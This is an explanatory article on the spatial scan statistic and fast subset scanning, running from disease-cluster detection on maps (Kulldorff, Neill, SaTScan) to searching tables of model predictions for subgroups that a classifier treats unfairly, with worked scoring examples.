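# The spatial scan statistic and subset scanning for finding biased subgroups in machine-learning audits

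## The problem of finding a group nobody named in advance

The spatial scan statistic is a method for finding the part of a map where cases of a disease most exceed the expected number, and for judging whether chance alone could produce so large an excess. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, published it in the 1990s. Daniel Neill, a computer scientist, and colleagues later developed subset scanning, which runs the same kind of search over much larger collections of candidate groups. They then applied it to tables of machine-learning predictions to find the people for whom a model's predictions fit worst. In this kind of audit, someone compares a model's outputs with what happened to the people concerned, often without access to the model itself.

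An auditor usually begins with groups that already have names, such as women or Black people. A model can pass an audit of each group and still be biased against a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example in which a population divides evenly and independently by race (Black or white) and by sex, and a model gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each sex get the label, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no disparity, even though every Black man gets the label and no Black woman does.

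The case is deliberately extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar failures when they applied standard learning methods to real data. Repairing a model for the named groups does not reliably help. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports 2019 experiments on common repair methods, such as reweighting the training data and adjusting the model's outputs afterwards. The repaired models often met the fairness requirement on single attributes but substantially violated it on combinations of them.

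Epidemiologists had faced the same difficulty when looking for disease clusters on maps. A cluster may lie anywhere and be of any size, and people tend to notice it because the numbers there already look bad. *Breast Cancer Clusters in the Northeast United States* (Kulldorff, Feuer and colleagues, 1997) describes an investigation that the US Congress ordered after reports of high breast cancer mortality on Long Island. The investigation also had to include the two northeastern counties with the highest death rates in 1983–1987 among those with at least 30 cases, which were Schoharie in New York and Tolland in Connecticut. The excess that had put them on the list disappeared in the next five years, when deaths in the two counties were 19.8% and 16.3% below the expected number. Kulldorff and colleagues use the term preselection bias for this problem, in which the same cases are used to suggest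 a hypothesis and then to test it.

### What the auditor measures

A classifier is a program that sorts records into categories, for instance loan applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers. Most classifiers compute a predicted probability for each record, then label records above some threshold as positive. An auditor can examine the labels or the probabilities.

For labels, a common measure is the false positive rate, which is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the classifier labelled positive. If 200 applicants repaid their loans and the classifier had predicted that 30 of them would default, the rate is 15%. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) restates the toy case for this measure. When the true outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, all four named groups have the same false positive rate, but the rate is 100% for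 Black men and zero for Black women.

The usual check for predicted probabilities is calibration, the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in five people with a predicted default probability of 0.2 should go on to default. Calibration can also hold on average but fail in a subgroup. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers all have a predicted probability of 0.2 and that 200 of them default, as predicted. If 100 of these borrowers are women under 25 and 30 of those women default, their default rate is 30%, while the other 900 borrowers have 170 defaults, a rate of about 19%.

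Chance alone can produce 30 defaults when 20 are expected, so whether the excess is evidence of anything depends on how likely that is. The null hypothesis states precisely what it means for nothing unusual to be happening, which here is that each of the 100 women defaults independently with probability 0.2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 30 or more defaults among 100 women, it is about 0.011. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means accepting a false alarm in up to one in twenty tests when nothing is wrong.

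A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed outcomes under a rival hypothesis by their probability under the null. If the rival hypothesis is that the women's true default rate is 0.3, the ratio is (0.3/0.2)³⁰ × (0.7/0.8)⁷⁰, or about 17. Scan methods mostly use its logarithm, here 2.8, to score a candidate. The analyst chose the rate of 0.3 after seeing the women's outcomes, because it fits them best, so the ratio can never fall below 1. A ratio of 17 does not mean the odds are 17 to 1 that the model is wrong about these women.

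### Why testing each candidate separately fails

A p-value of 0.011 would be reasonable evidence if the auditor had chosen to test women under 25 before looking at the data. But auditors usually don't choose a group in advance, and a very large number of other groups could have turned up instead.

Suppose a table has four attributes with five values each, such as age band, district, occupation and education. A subgroup consists of the people who match a chosen set of values on each attribute. Each attribute has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of values, including the full set, which amounts to ignoring that attribute. Four attributes therefore give 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the auditor runs a 5% test on each subgroup, about 46,000 will look biased by chance. Up to about 10,000 would have a p-value as low as that of the young women.

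These subgroups overlap heavily, so false alarms tend to occur together, but the overlap does not lower their expected number. Neill's doctoral thesis, *Detection of Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Clusters* (2006), gives the example of 1,000 zip codes on a day with no outbreak. Testing each at the 5% level gives 50 expected false alarms, whether or not the tests are independent. Kulldorff and colleagues give a real example. If Congress had applied its selection rule to 1988–1992, it would have picked Essex County in New York, where 51 women died of breast cancer against about 40 expected. That excess has a p-value of about 0.05 when tested alone and 1 when the test allows for a search of the whole Northeast. *Evaluating cluster alarms* reports that an excess of brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico, was also not significant after adjusting for how the alarm arose. The breast cancer excess on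 Long Island, however, remained significant when the test allowed for the search of the Northeast.

Testing only the smallest units limits false alarms but can miss modest effects. The table above has 5⁴ = 625 cells, each with one value per attribute, and 625 tests yield only about 31 false alarms. But if a cell has six defaults among 20 people where the model predicts four, the p-value is 0.20, and no auditor would investigate. Ten such cells together have 60 defaults among 200 people against a prediction of 40, with a p-value below 0.001. Neill makes the same point about maps, where a single zip code two standard deviations above its expected count may not merit an alarm, but several adjacent ones probably do. The search therefore has to cover combinations of units, which vastly increases the number of tests.

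The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, but this stricter threshold makes real bias harder to detect. With 923,521 tests, the 100 young women would need 44 defaults to raise an alarm, compared with 28 in a single test.

The definition of a group must also be limited because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies if that set counts as a group. They therefore consider only subgroups that a fixed family of rules over the protected attributes can describe. There may still be many of these subgroups, but the sample needed to estimate all their rates to a given accuracy grows only roughly with the logarithm of their number. Finding a violating subgroup is harder computationally. They prove that, in the worst case, it is as difficult as a learning problem for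 which nobody expects a fast and always reliable algorithm, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

The same paper criticises an early version of Zhe Zhang and Neill's method for auditing classifiers. Kearns and colleagues object that searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting, or mistaking noise in one dataset for a pattern. The objection is fair if an auditor reads the highest-scoring subgroup's p-value as though no other subgroup had been tested. It is weaker if the test accounts for the search, as every scan statistic is meant to do.

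### Cluster detection before Kulldorff

Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein (2009), in *Scan Statistics*, trace that idea to a problem the US Navy gave a group of analysts in 1961. Joseph Naus, then a graduate student at Harvard, worked on it. The problem is to find the probability that, when N points are scattered at random along a line of length 1, a window of width w sliding along the line contains k or more of them at some position. The scan statistic is the largest number of points the window contains at any position, although the name came into use only about fifteen years later.

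A sliding window finds clusters that fixed divisions cut in half. In an example from Northern Kentucky University (NKU), the case counts for eight successive periods are 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1. A sliding window two periods wide finds a maximum of 3 cases, in the second and third periods. Dividing the series into four fixed pairs gives a maximum of 2, because a boundary separates those two periods.

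Naus addressed the multiple-testing problem by testing only the largest count in any window. The analyst works out how large that count tends to be if the points are scattered uniformly at random, then compares the observed maximum with it. This is a single test, however many windows there are. But the exact formula Naus published in 1965 covered only clusters containing more than half of all the points, and a usable approximation for the general case came in 1982. The analyst also had to fix the window's width beforehand. And a uniform scatter is a poor null hypothesis for disease, since cases gather wherever people live.

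Work on maps developed separately for some time. *An up-to-date review of scan statistics* (Abolhassani and Prates, 2021) begins with Choynowski, who in 1959 tested cities one at a time for an excess of brain tumours. This method had a multiple-testing problem and could find only clusters that matched a city's borders. In 1987, Stan Openshaw and colleagues addressed the border problem with the Geographical Analysis Machine, a program that laid a grid over the map, drew circles around the grid points, tested each circle by simulation and plotted every significant one. Neill describes circles of a fixed radius, while Abolhassani and Prates describe a radius that grew in steps. Early runs took more than a month of mainframe time, according to the University of Leeds' *Geographical Analysis Machine (GAM) Mark 1 history*.

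In data on childhood leukaemia in northern England, the machine found the cluster already suspected near the Sellafield nuclear plant and, according to the University of Leeds, a stronger, previously unknown one in Gateshead. But it would also have drawn circles on a map of random cases. For this reason, Abolhassani and Prates advise a very strict significance threshold, such as 0.001, though even that leaves about 1,000 false circles in a search of a million. People had to judge by eye which circles to believe.

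*Monitoring for clusters of disease* (Turnbull, Iwano and colleagues, 1990) came closer with a method designed to allow for uneven population and avoid forming hypotheses after the fact. The procedure builds overlapping areas that all contain the same number of people, so the case counts are directly comparable and a high count cannot simply reflect a crowded district. However, the user has to choose the population size. A cluster among 2,000 people is diluted when every area holds 20,000, and trying several sizes reintroduces the multiple testing problem.

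Besag and Newell (1991), in *The Detection of Clusters in Rare Diseases*, separated the question of whether cases cluster across a region from the question of where the hot spots are. To find hot spots, they fixed the number of cases instead of the number of people. According to NKU's *Besag & Newell's Test*, the method expands a circle from each district until it contains k cases, then counts the districts needed. A small number of districts, relative to their population, suggests a hot spot. Here too the user must choose k, and each candidate gets its own test, so the problem of false alarms remains. Besag and Newell expected the results to prompt local investigations but rarely to be conclusive on their own, which is also a sensible expectation for an audit.

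By 1991, users could test a whole search at once with Naus's maximum and handle uneven populations with the map methods, but they still had to guess the size of the cluster. *Spatial disease clusters* (Kulldorff and Nagarwalla, 1995) removed the need to guess with a likelihood-ratio test for clusters of any size, anywhere in the study region.

### From the map to the audit

In *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection*, Neill and Moore (2005) reduce the map problem to a set of locations, a count and a baseline for each location, and a collection of regions to search. The baseline is the number of cases expected if nothing unusual is happening. The locations do not have to be places, and a table of predictions has a counterpart for each of these elements.

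On a map, the baseline comes from census figures or past counts, and an excess suggests something about the place. In an audit, the baseline comes from the model under examination, so an excess is evidence against the model. The search also has to change. A circle is a sensible shape for a cluster of districts because districts have neighbours. Occupations don't, so a search over attribute values needs another way to keep the number of candidates manageable.

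| On the map | In the audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Attribute value | "Under 25" |
| Observed cases | Observed outcomes | 30 defaults |
| Expected cases | Sum of predicted probabilities | 100 × 0.2 = 20 defaults |
| Region (a set of locations) | Subgroup (a set of values on each attribute) | Women under 25 in any district |

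## How Kulldorff's scan finds a cluster on a map

Kulldorff's scan scores every circle on a map, keeps the highest score, and estimates how often a map with no cluster would have a top score at least that high. Kulldorff and Nagarwalla introduced it in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995). Kulldorff's *A Spatial Scan Statistic* (1997) gave the general theory, which allows windows of many sizes and shapes and a background risk that varies across the map in any known way.

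The scan uses a case count, a population and the coordinates of the centre for each location, such as a census tract. It can also use exact coordinates for each person. The analyst centres a circle on one location and gradually expands it. Each time the edge reaches another location's centre, the circle takes in all of that location's cases and people. Its contents change only at these points, so the number of different circles is finite even though there are infinitely many possible radii. The analyst stops expanding the circle at a limit, commonly half of the population at risk, and starts again from the next location.

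Kulldorff and Nagarwalla tried the method on leukaemia in upstate New York, which Turnbull and colleagues had studied with their fixed-population method. According to Northern Kentucky University's *GeoMed*, the data set has 592 cases diagnosed between 1978 and 1982 in eight counties, with 1980 census populations for 790 subregions. The average is 0.75 cases per subregion, so testing subregions one at a time would be close to useless. If all the subregions had the same population, each of the 790 centres would have about 395 circles within the half-population limit, for a total of about 312,000.

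### Scoring a circle

The score F(S) of a circle S is a log-likelihood ratio. Kulldorff worked out one version for counts and one for yes-or-no data.

The version for counts uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent, fairly rare events. The expected number of cases in each location is its baseline multiplied by a disease rate. Under the null hypothesis, one rate applies to the whole map. Under the rival hypothesis, the rate is q inside S and a lower value, r, outside. Write C and B for the cases and baseline inside S, and C_all and B_all for the totals. The probability of the data under the rival hypothesis is then proportional to

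q^C × e^(−qB) × r^(C_all − C) × e^(−r(B_all − B))

The factors left out are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel in the ratio. The rates that make the data most probable are the observed ones, q = C/B and r = (C_all − C)/(B_all − B). With these values the two exponentials multiply to e^(−C_all). The null hypothesis has a single best-fitting rate, C_all/B_all, which gives e^(−C_all) as well, so the exponentials cancel too. Taking the natural logarithm of what remains gives

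F(S) = C log(C/B) + (C_all − C) log((C_all − C)/(B_all − B)) − C_all log(C_all/B_all)

This holds when the rate is higher inside than outside. Otherwise the score is zero, because the scan searches only for excesses.

Suppose a map has 100 cases and a total baseline of 100, so the last term is zero. One area has 20 cases against 10 expected, and a smaller area has 12 cases against 4 expected.

| | Larger area | Smaller area |
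|---|---|---|
| Cases and baseline | 20 against 10 | 12 against 4 |
| Inside term | 20 log(20/10) = 13.863 | 12 log(12/4) = 13.183 |
| Outside term | 80 log(80/90) = −9.423 | 88 log(88/96) = −7.657 |
| Score | 4.44 | 5.53 |

The larger area has more surplus cases, 10 against 8, but the smaller one scores higher. A count with a mean of 10 typically varies by about 3.2 by chance, and a count with a mean of 4 by about 2. The surplus is therefore about three times the usual variation in the larger area and four times in the smaller. If the analyst had picked each area beforehand, the p-values would be about 0.002 and 0.0007. A high ratio alone is not enough for a high score. Two cases against 0.5 expected is a ratio of four, but it scores only 1.28.

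The yes-or-no version uses the Bernoulli model, in which each person is either a case or not, with probability p inside the circle and q outside. The null hypothesis is that p equals q. For c cases among n people, let L(c, n) = c log(c/n) + (n − c) log(1 − c/n). With n people inside the circle and N on the whole map, the score is

F(S) = L(C, n) + L(C_all − C, N − n) − L(C_all, N)

The Poisson and Bernoulli versions give nearly the same score when a disease is rare. If the 100 cases come from 10,000 people, 1,000 of them in the larger area, the Bernoulli score is 4.50 instead of 4.44. If the cases come from only 400 people, 40 of them in that area, the Bernoulli score is 6.51. It is higher because half of the people in the area are now cases, against 22% elsewhere, and a yes-or-no outcome this common varies less by chance than a Poisson count does. In an audit, outcomes such as loan default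 are often common enough for the choice of version to matter.

The population in a Bernoulli scan can be a subset of the people who live in a place. Costa and Kulldorff (2009), in *Applications of Spatial Scan Statistics*, describe scans in which the population is everyone diagnosed with breast cancer and the cases are those whose cancer was already at a late stage. A cluster may indicate an area that needs better screening. Similarly, in a scan for false positives, the population is everyone whose true outcome was negative and the cases are those the classifier labelled positive.

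### Testing the highest score

The circle with the highest score is the most likely cluster, and its score is the scan statistic. No general formula gives the distribution of this maximum when populations are uneven and the circles vary in size, so Kulldorff and Nagarwalla simulated it. In Abolhassani and Prates's description, a computer keeps the map and its population but scatters the same total number of cases at random, in proportion to population. It scans the new map with the same circles and records the highest score, and it does all this 999 times. If k simulated maps have a higher top score than the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000, so seven such maps give 0.008. The added 1 counts the real map, which makes 0.001 the lowest possible p-value.

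This accounts for the search because every simulated map is searched in the same way. It also allows for the overlap between circles, which a Bonferroni correction ignores. But the p-value is reliable only to the extent that the simulated maps are realistic, which is harder to achieve in an audit.

The R Project (2023) hosts a log from SaTScan, the free software Kulldorff developed for these scans. The run used typical settings, with circular windows containing at most half the population, at least two cases per cluster and 999 simulated maps. Another log, from the R Project's test files for New York data, lists an area of 8,839 people with 11 cases, where 4.61 were expected. Someone who noticed that area first and tested it alone would get a p-value of about 0.008. Its p-value in the scan is 0.976, because nearly all the simulated maps had a higher score somewhere.

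Runner-up clusters can go through the same test, but Neill warns that it is somewhat conservative for them because it compares a second-best score with the best scores of the simulated maps. A strong cluster also raises the average that other areas must exceed. One remedy is to remove the strongest cluster and scan again. Costa and Kulldorff describe a study of childhood deaths in Burkina Faso in which Sankoh and colleagues did this. After they removed the top-ranked village, the previous runner-up became the most likely cluster.

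Kulldorff's 1997 paper also proves that the likelihood ratio test is "individually most powerful" for finding a single area of raised risk. In Neill's summary, if the data follow the model, no other statistic is more likely to detect the cluster with the same candidate regions and false alarm rate. The theorem is a good reason to use this score, but it applies only when there is one cluster, the rate is the same throughout it, and its shape is among the candidates. It doesn't cover two separate clusters or a cluster in a river valley that no circle fits. It also doesn't show that the scan is more likely to detect a cluster than a test of one place chosen beforehand.

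### What the scan has found

The first two versions of the SaTScan software date from Kulldorff's time in the National Cancer Institute's Biometry Research Group, according to the institute's *SaTScan™* page. The software is still in everyday use. For example, the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR, 2025) publishes a tutorial on exploring cancer data with it.

One of the clearest successes Costa and Kulldorff report concerns variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease that people probably catch from infected beef. Cousens and colleagues scanned 84 cases and found one significant cluster, which contained only five of them. This gave investigators a small enough area to look for what the five people had in common, and they identified a local butcher's shop as the likely source.

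A scan can also give a reason not to investigate. After the press reported a cluster of childhood leukaemia in Sweden, Hjalmars and colleagues scanned the country and found no significant clusters. The reported cluster appeared in the results but ranked below the top three.

### What the baseline leaves out

Any difference between places that the baseline doesn't account for can show up as a cluster. Costa and Kulldorff insist that cancer studies always adjust for age, because otherwise areas with many older residents will have significant clusters. The usual adjustment multiplies the number of people in each age group in a location by that group's case rate across the whole map, then adds up the results.

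Suppose the rate is 1 per 10,000 for people under 65 and 10 per 10,000 for people 65 and over, who make up a fifth of the population. The overall rate is then 2.8 per 10,000. A town of 10,000 people, half of them 65 or over, should have 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 cases. Without the age adjustment, its baseline would be 2.8 cases, and an ordinary year would look like a near doubling of risk.

Analysts often also adjust for ethnicity, education or how urban an area is. This adjustment removes clusters that these factors explain and may reveal others that they had hidden. But an analyst who adjusts for ethnicity can no longer find an excess that follows ethnic lines, which may be the one that matters. An auditor has to make the same decision about each attribute they could include in the baseline.

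Comparing counts inside a circle with counts outside it can hide a widespread increase. If every count on the map is exactly ten times its baseline, every circle scores zero. Neill describes a milder case in which half of the map has a 20% rise. The scan compares this with a rise of 10% over the whole map, so the excess looks much smaller than it is. Unusually low counts in one district can also make normal counts elsewhere look high.

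Neill's alternative, the expectation-based scan, treats the baseline as the number of cases to expect in each place, whereas Kulldorff's scan uses it only to work out how the cases should divide between places. The Poisson score becomes C log(C/B) + B − C, with no outside term, and the two areas in the worked example score 3.86 and 5.18. This version can detect a rise that covers the whole map, but it gives false alarms if the baseline is too low everywhere. Neill (2009) tested twelve variants of the scan on synthetic outbreaks and recommended against Kulldorff's score when outbreaks are large or daily counts are low. In an audit, a model's predicted probabilities add up to an expected number of cases, so the auditor can use either scan. A model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same factor fails the expectation-based test but may pass Kulldorff's.

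### How large a cluster may be

A circle that holds 80% of the population and has a raised rate is easier to understand as a shortage of cases among the other 20%. This is the main argument for limiting circles to half the population, although that limit still allows very large areas. On a map with 10,000 cases, an area with 4,200 cases where 4,000 were expected has an excess of just 5% but scores 8.3, more than either area in the worked example. Neill finds that slight, widespread excesses like this are more likely to come from a poor baseline than from an outbreak, and proposes scores that count only increases above a chosen threshold.

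Lowering the maximum circle size gives more useful locations and fewer circles to score, but the scan may miss a large cluster or report only part of it. A 2024 tutorial by Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues on detecting outbreaks with SaTScan treats the maximum as something to tune. According to its abstract on the SaTScan website, it covers what to do when clusters are too large to be of interest, or when alarms are late, missing, false or too numerous. Tuning on past data is reasonable, but an analyst who tries several maximums on the same data and reports the most striking result brings back the multiple-testing problem.

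### Adding time

A week-long outbreak may not show up in a year's total. The space-time scan therefore replaces the circle with a cylinder whose base is an area on the map and whose height is a period of time. Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic* describes a cylinder that moves through every place and time and grows in both space and time up to a limit. The score is the same as before, except that the cases and baselines cover only the chosen period.

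A retrospective scan looks for clusters at any time in the data, while a prospective scan considers only cylinders that reach the current date. Health departments use prospective scans to watch for outbreaks because they need to find those that are still happening. The restriction also leaves far fewer cylinders to check. Thirty days of data contain 465 periods of one or more whole days, but only 30 end on the current date.

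Costa and Kulldorff describe how Mostashari and colleagues applied the idea to West Nile virus, using the public's daily reports of dead birds. In most cases, clusters of dead birds appeared before anyone had collected infected birds or mosquitoes in the area or reported human cases nearby. A later example, listed in SaTScan's bibliography, is a 2021 paper by Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues on detecting COVID-19 clusters in New York City in June and July 2020.

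Daily scanning has its own multiple-testing problem. On data with no outbreak, a test run every day at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year, even though each day's p-value accounts for that day's search. An auditor who scans each month's predictions would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Circles and other shapes

Circles suit compact clusters. If the true cluster is long or irregular, a circle either misses part of it or includes ordinary areas, and both lower the score. Ellipses and rectangles can follow a narrow cluster, such as one that forms when wind carries a pathogen. Kulldorff and colleagues added an elliptical window in 2006. Using more shapes adds candidates, which take more time to search and raise the score that a real cluster has to beat.

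*A flexibly shaped spatial scan statistic for detecting clusters* (Tango and Takahashi, 2005) goes further by allowing a cluster to be any connected group of neighbouring areas up to a set size. One of its simulated maps includes four areas with three times the normal risk. The circular scan found two of them, with 35 cases against about 10 expected and a score of 20.1. The flexible scan found all four and scored 29.7, but it also included a fifth area where the true risk was normal. By chance, that area had 4 cases against 1.26 expected, and the data could not have distinguished it from the four high-risk areas.

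A third method in the comparison, by Duczmal and colleagues, had no such limit on shape. It selected the same five areas and added others with normal risk, including three whose counts were only 20% to 44% above expectation. Adding any one of those three to the flexible scan's cluster would lower its score, so the search probably included them because they connected to more distant areas with high counts.

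Abolhassani and Prates describe the same tendency, which they call the octopus effect, in a method by Assunção and colleagues. The method links neighbouring areas with similar rates into a tree, then removes one link at a time and scores the smaller of the two pieces. It is fast because it scores fewer candidates than there are areas on the map, but the clusters it finds are often larger than the true ones. Costa, Assunção and Kulldorff later tried stricter rules, including one that gives more compact clusters by adding a new area only if it touches at least two areas already in the cluster.

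Abolhassani and Prates report that scans tend to favour places divided into many small areas. A city with hundreds of census tracts has far more overlapping circles than a rural county with three, so it has more chances of a high score when there is no real cluster. The p-value for the whole map remains valid, but false alarms will fall mostly in the city, and the scan has less power to detect a real cluster in the countryside. In a table of people, an attribute with twenty values similarly has more chances of a high score than one with two.

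Computing time limited the choice of shape for years. Neill reported in 2006 that SaTScan took four hours on 60,000 records at 8,400 locations and could not run on 600,000 records at 17,000 locations. A search of all rectangles in US public health data would have taken several weeks. Faster computers help with circles, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of locations. Searching every subset of locations, with no restriction on shape, is infeasible even on faster computers, since 1,000 zip codes have 2^1000 subsets, a 302-digit number, and each simulated map would need the same search.

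## Searching every subset without scoring each one

For many scores, the highest-scoring subset of N locations can be found by ranking the locations and scoring only N subsets. Neill (2012) proved this in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* for Kulldorff's score and several expectation-based ones. A search of 1,000 zip codes then scores only 1,000 subsets and still finds the best one. Earlier searches over irregular shapes mostly used heuristics such as simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error that may return a subset scoring well below the best.

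### The expectation-based Poisson score

The expectation-based Poisson score, C log(C/B) + B − C, comes from an alternative hypothesis in which the mean count is q times the baseline inside the subset, for some q above 1, and equal to the baseline outside. Each location in the subset, with count c and baseline b, then contributes c log q + b(1 − q) to the log-likelihood ratio. These contributions add up to C log q + B(1 − q). If C is greater than B, the sum is largest at q = C/B, which gives the score above. Otherwise the score is zero.

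*An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) compared the expectation-based Poisson score with Kulldorff's by adding simulated week-long outbreaks to health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Both scores used thresholds that allowed one false alarm a month. When an outbreak affected all 88 zip codes in the emergency department data, the expectation-based Poisson score detected it every time, after about 2.5 days on average. Kulldorff's score detected only 35% to 40% of these outbreaks.

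Kulldorff's score did better on sales of fever medicine, detecting small and medium outbreaks about 1.2 days sooner. These sales averaged 1,322 a day with a standard deviation of 280, whereas a Poisson count of that size would have a standard deviation of about 36. Some of the extra variation is predictable, but the baseline can miss the rest. Neill had suggested before the experiment that Kulldorff's score might be less affected by such errors when they occur across the whole map. The fast search works with both scores.

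### Ranking the locations

A score has the linear-time subset scanning property if there is a way of ranking the items so that some top-ranked group always has the highest score of any subset. In symbols,

max F(S) over all subsets S = max F({top j items}) over j = 1, 2, …, N

For both Poisson scores, the ranking is by the ratio of count to baseline. Four locations have 15 non-empty subsets, but the scan has to score only four of them:

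| Location | Count and baseline | Ratio | Running totals | Expectation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 against 4 | 3.0 | 12 against 4 | 5.18 |
| Second | 8 against 4 | 2.0 | 20 against 8 | 6.33 |
| Third | 5 against 5 | 1.0 | 25 against 13 | 4.35 |
| Fourth | 3 against 6 | 0.5 | 28 against 19 | 1.86 |

The best subset is the first two locations, and none of the 11 unscored subsets can beat it. Kulldorff's score for the same four groups is 3.36, 4.92, 3.41 and 0, so the same two locations score highest. Ranking N locations takes about N log N steps, and scoring the groups takes N more because each score needs only the running totals.

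The first theorem in Neill's paper gives conditions under which this always works. The score must depend only on two totals, X and Y, which are the sums of the items' x and y values, and every y must be positive. The score must increase with X and be quasi-convex, meaning that its value anywhere on a line segment is never higher than the larger of its values at the two ends. The right ranking is then by x/y. For the Poisson scores, X is the count and Y is the baseline.

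The proof, which Neill calls proof by inclusion, starts with a best subset that skips a higher-ranked item, "out", while including a lower-ranked item, "in". Consider two changes to this subset:

1. Remove "in", which gives the totals (X − x_in, Y − y_in).
2. Add "out", which gives the totals (X + x_out, Y + y_out).

A weighted average of the two new pairs of totals, with weight y_out/(y_in + y_out) on the first and y_in/(y_in + y_out) on the second, has the original Y. Its X is at least as large as the original because "out" has the higher ratio, so its score is at least as high. By quasi-convexity, at least one of the two changed subsets scores at least as high as the average. The better of the two changes, removing "in" or adding "out", therefore never lowers the score. Each such change narrows the gap in the ranking, and repeating it leads to a top-ranked group with no gap.

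In the example, the subset containing only the first and third locations scores 2.81. It skips the second location, which ranks above the third. Removing the third raises the score to 5.18, while keeping the third and adding the second raises it to 4.35.

The property does not identify the best subset of a given size. Neill's counterexample has one location with 10 cases against 1 expected and another with 100 against 50. The first ranks higher because its ratio is higher, but the second scores higher alone, 19.3 against 14.0. An auditor who wants the highest-scoring set of three districts therefore can't just take the three with the highest ratios. The best subset overall still consists of top-ranked locations, since the two in Neill's example score 25.6 together.

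Others had used similar rankings before. Pehlivanian and Neill (2022), in *Efficient Optimization of Partition Scan Statistics via the Consecutive Partitions Property*, credit Chakravarty, Orlin and Rothblum with a related 1982 result on convex scores. Pehlivanian and Neill extend the idea from finding one unusual subset to dividing all the items into several levels of risk. Thirty items can be divided into ten groups in more than 10²² ways, but for scores such as Kulldorff's, the best division always consists of consecutive stretches of the ranking. Only about ten million divisions have this form, and the method finds the best one without listing them all, in time that grows with the square of the number of items.

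### Why the unrestricted search detects less

Neill tested the fast search on emergency department visits for coughs and shortness of breath in Allegheny County in 2004 and 2005. The visits averaged 44 a day across 97 zip codes. The search took about 0.04 seconds per day of data to find the best subset, whereas scoring every subset would take more than 10²⁰ years.

But the search detected outbreaks less well than the old circular scan. Neill simulated 2,000 outbreaks, 200 in each of ten areas, which included compact, elongated and irregular shapes. The extra cases increased steadily over two weeks, and the thresholds again allowed one false alarm a month. A missed outbreak counted as taking 14 days to detect. All the searches used the expectation-based Poisson score, so they differed only in the subsets they considered.

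| Search | Average days to detect | Outbreaks detected | Overlap with true area on last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 9.43 | 79.3% | 50.4% |
| All subsets | 10.25 | 70.8% | 32.0% |
| Subsets of ten neighbouring zip codes | 7.60 | Over 90% | 51.1% |

The unrestricted search does badly because it can also find a high-scoring subset when nothing is wrong. Suppose each of 100 districts has an expected count of 100 cases, and the actual counts vary only by chance. The best subset will typically be the 27 or so districts with the highest counts, which together are about 12% above their baseline and score about 20. A real 20% rise in five neighbouring districts scores only 9.4 by itself, even though the probability of such a large excess arising by chance in five districts chosen beforehand is less than 1 in 100,000. The rise is hard to detect in an unrestricted search because it adds only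 modestly to a score that is already high.

But Neill notes in *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* that a search can also be too restricted and miss clusters that fall outside its limits. The fast localized scan, the compromise in the last row of the table, takes each location with its nine nearest neighbours and finds the best subset of those ten. Each neighbourhood has 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the ranking leaves only ten to score. The saving grows quickly with the size of the neighbourhood. With 40 zip codes in each, searching a single day of data would take nearly two years without the ranking, but searching 100 days of data with it takes at most five seconds.

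The 7.60 days is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best result from twelve neighbourhood sizes that Neill tried on the same outbreaks. But the advantage over circles doesn't depend on that exact size, since every size tested from 5 to 45 detected outbreaks faster than circles did. Limiting neighbourhoods by distance instead of number of locations gave 7.64 days at best. Two other versions, which tried all neighbourhood sizes and penalized larger ones, gave 7.54 and 7.59 days.

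The circular and localized scans overlapped about equally with the true area, but they made different errors. Precision is the share of the flagged area that the outbreak affected, and recall is the share of the affected area that the scan flagged. Neill weighted both by each zip code's usual number of cases. At the settings with the best overlap, the localized scan had higher precision and lower recall than the circular scan. It tended to pick out the worst-affected zip codes, while the circular scan covered more of the outbreak but also included places with few or no extra cases. The localized scan had better precision and recall for elongated outbreaks, but lower recall for compact ones. Larger neighbourhoods raised recall and lowered precision. A place the localized scan leaves out may still be affected, especially if its count happened to be low that day.

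A subset of neighbouring locations can still have gaps. Finding the best connected subset is harder, because the top-ranked locations may not touch. Patil and Taillie's upper level set scan, published in 2004, used the same ranking but scored only the connected pieces of each top-ranked group. Neill gives an example of how this can fail, in which three outer locations each touch only a fourth, central one. Two of the outer locations have 10 cases against 1 expected, the third has 10 against 10, and the centre has none against 1. The best connected subset is the two high locations plus the centre, with a Kulldorff score of 12.9. The upper level set scan never scores that subset, and the best one it does score gets 8.2. GraphScan, developed later by Speakman, McFowland and Neill, is guaranteed to find the best connected subset.

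### Penalties on individual locations

A neighbourhood of ten locations treats the tenth-nearest like the nearest and excludes the eleventh. A gradual penalty for distance would be more realistic, but even a simple penalty can make a search in ranked order miss the best subset. *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one location that has 5 cases against 2 expected and two that each have 68 against 55. After subtracting one point per location, the top-ranked location scores 0.58, the top two score 0.06 and all three score 0.47. The two large locations together score highest, at 0.86, but the search never tests them without the small one because it ranks first.

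They fix the factor q first. Each location then contributes c log q + b(1 − q) plus its own bonus or penalty, and the best subset for that q contains every location with a positive contribution. As q increases, a location's contribution can become positive only once and stop being positive only once. N locations therefore produce at most 2N changes, so there are at most 2N subsets to score.

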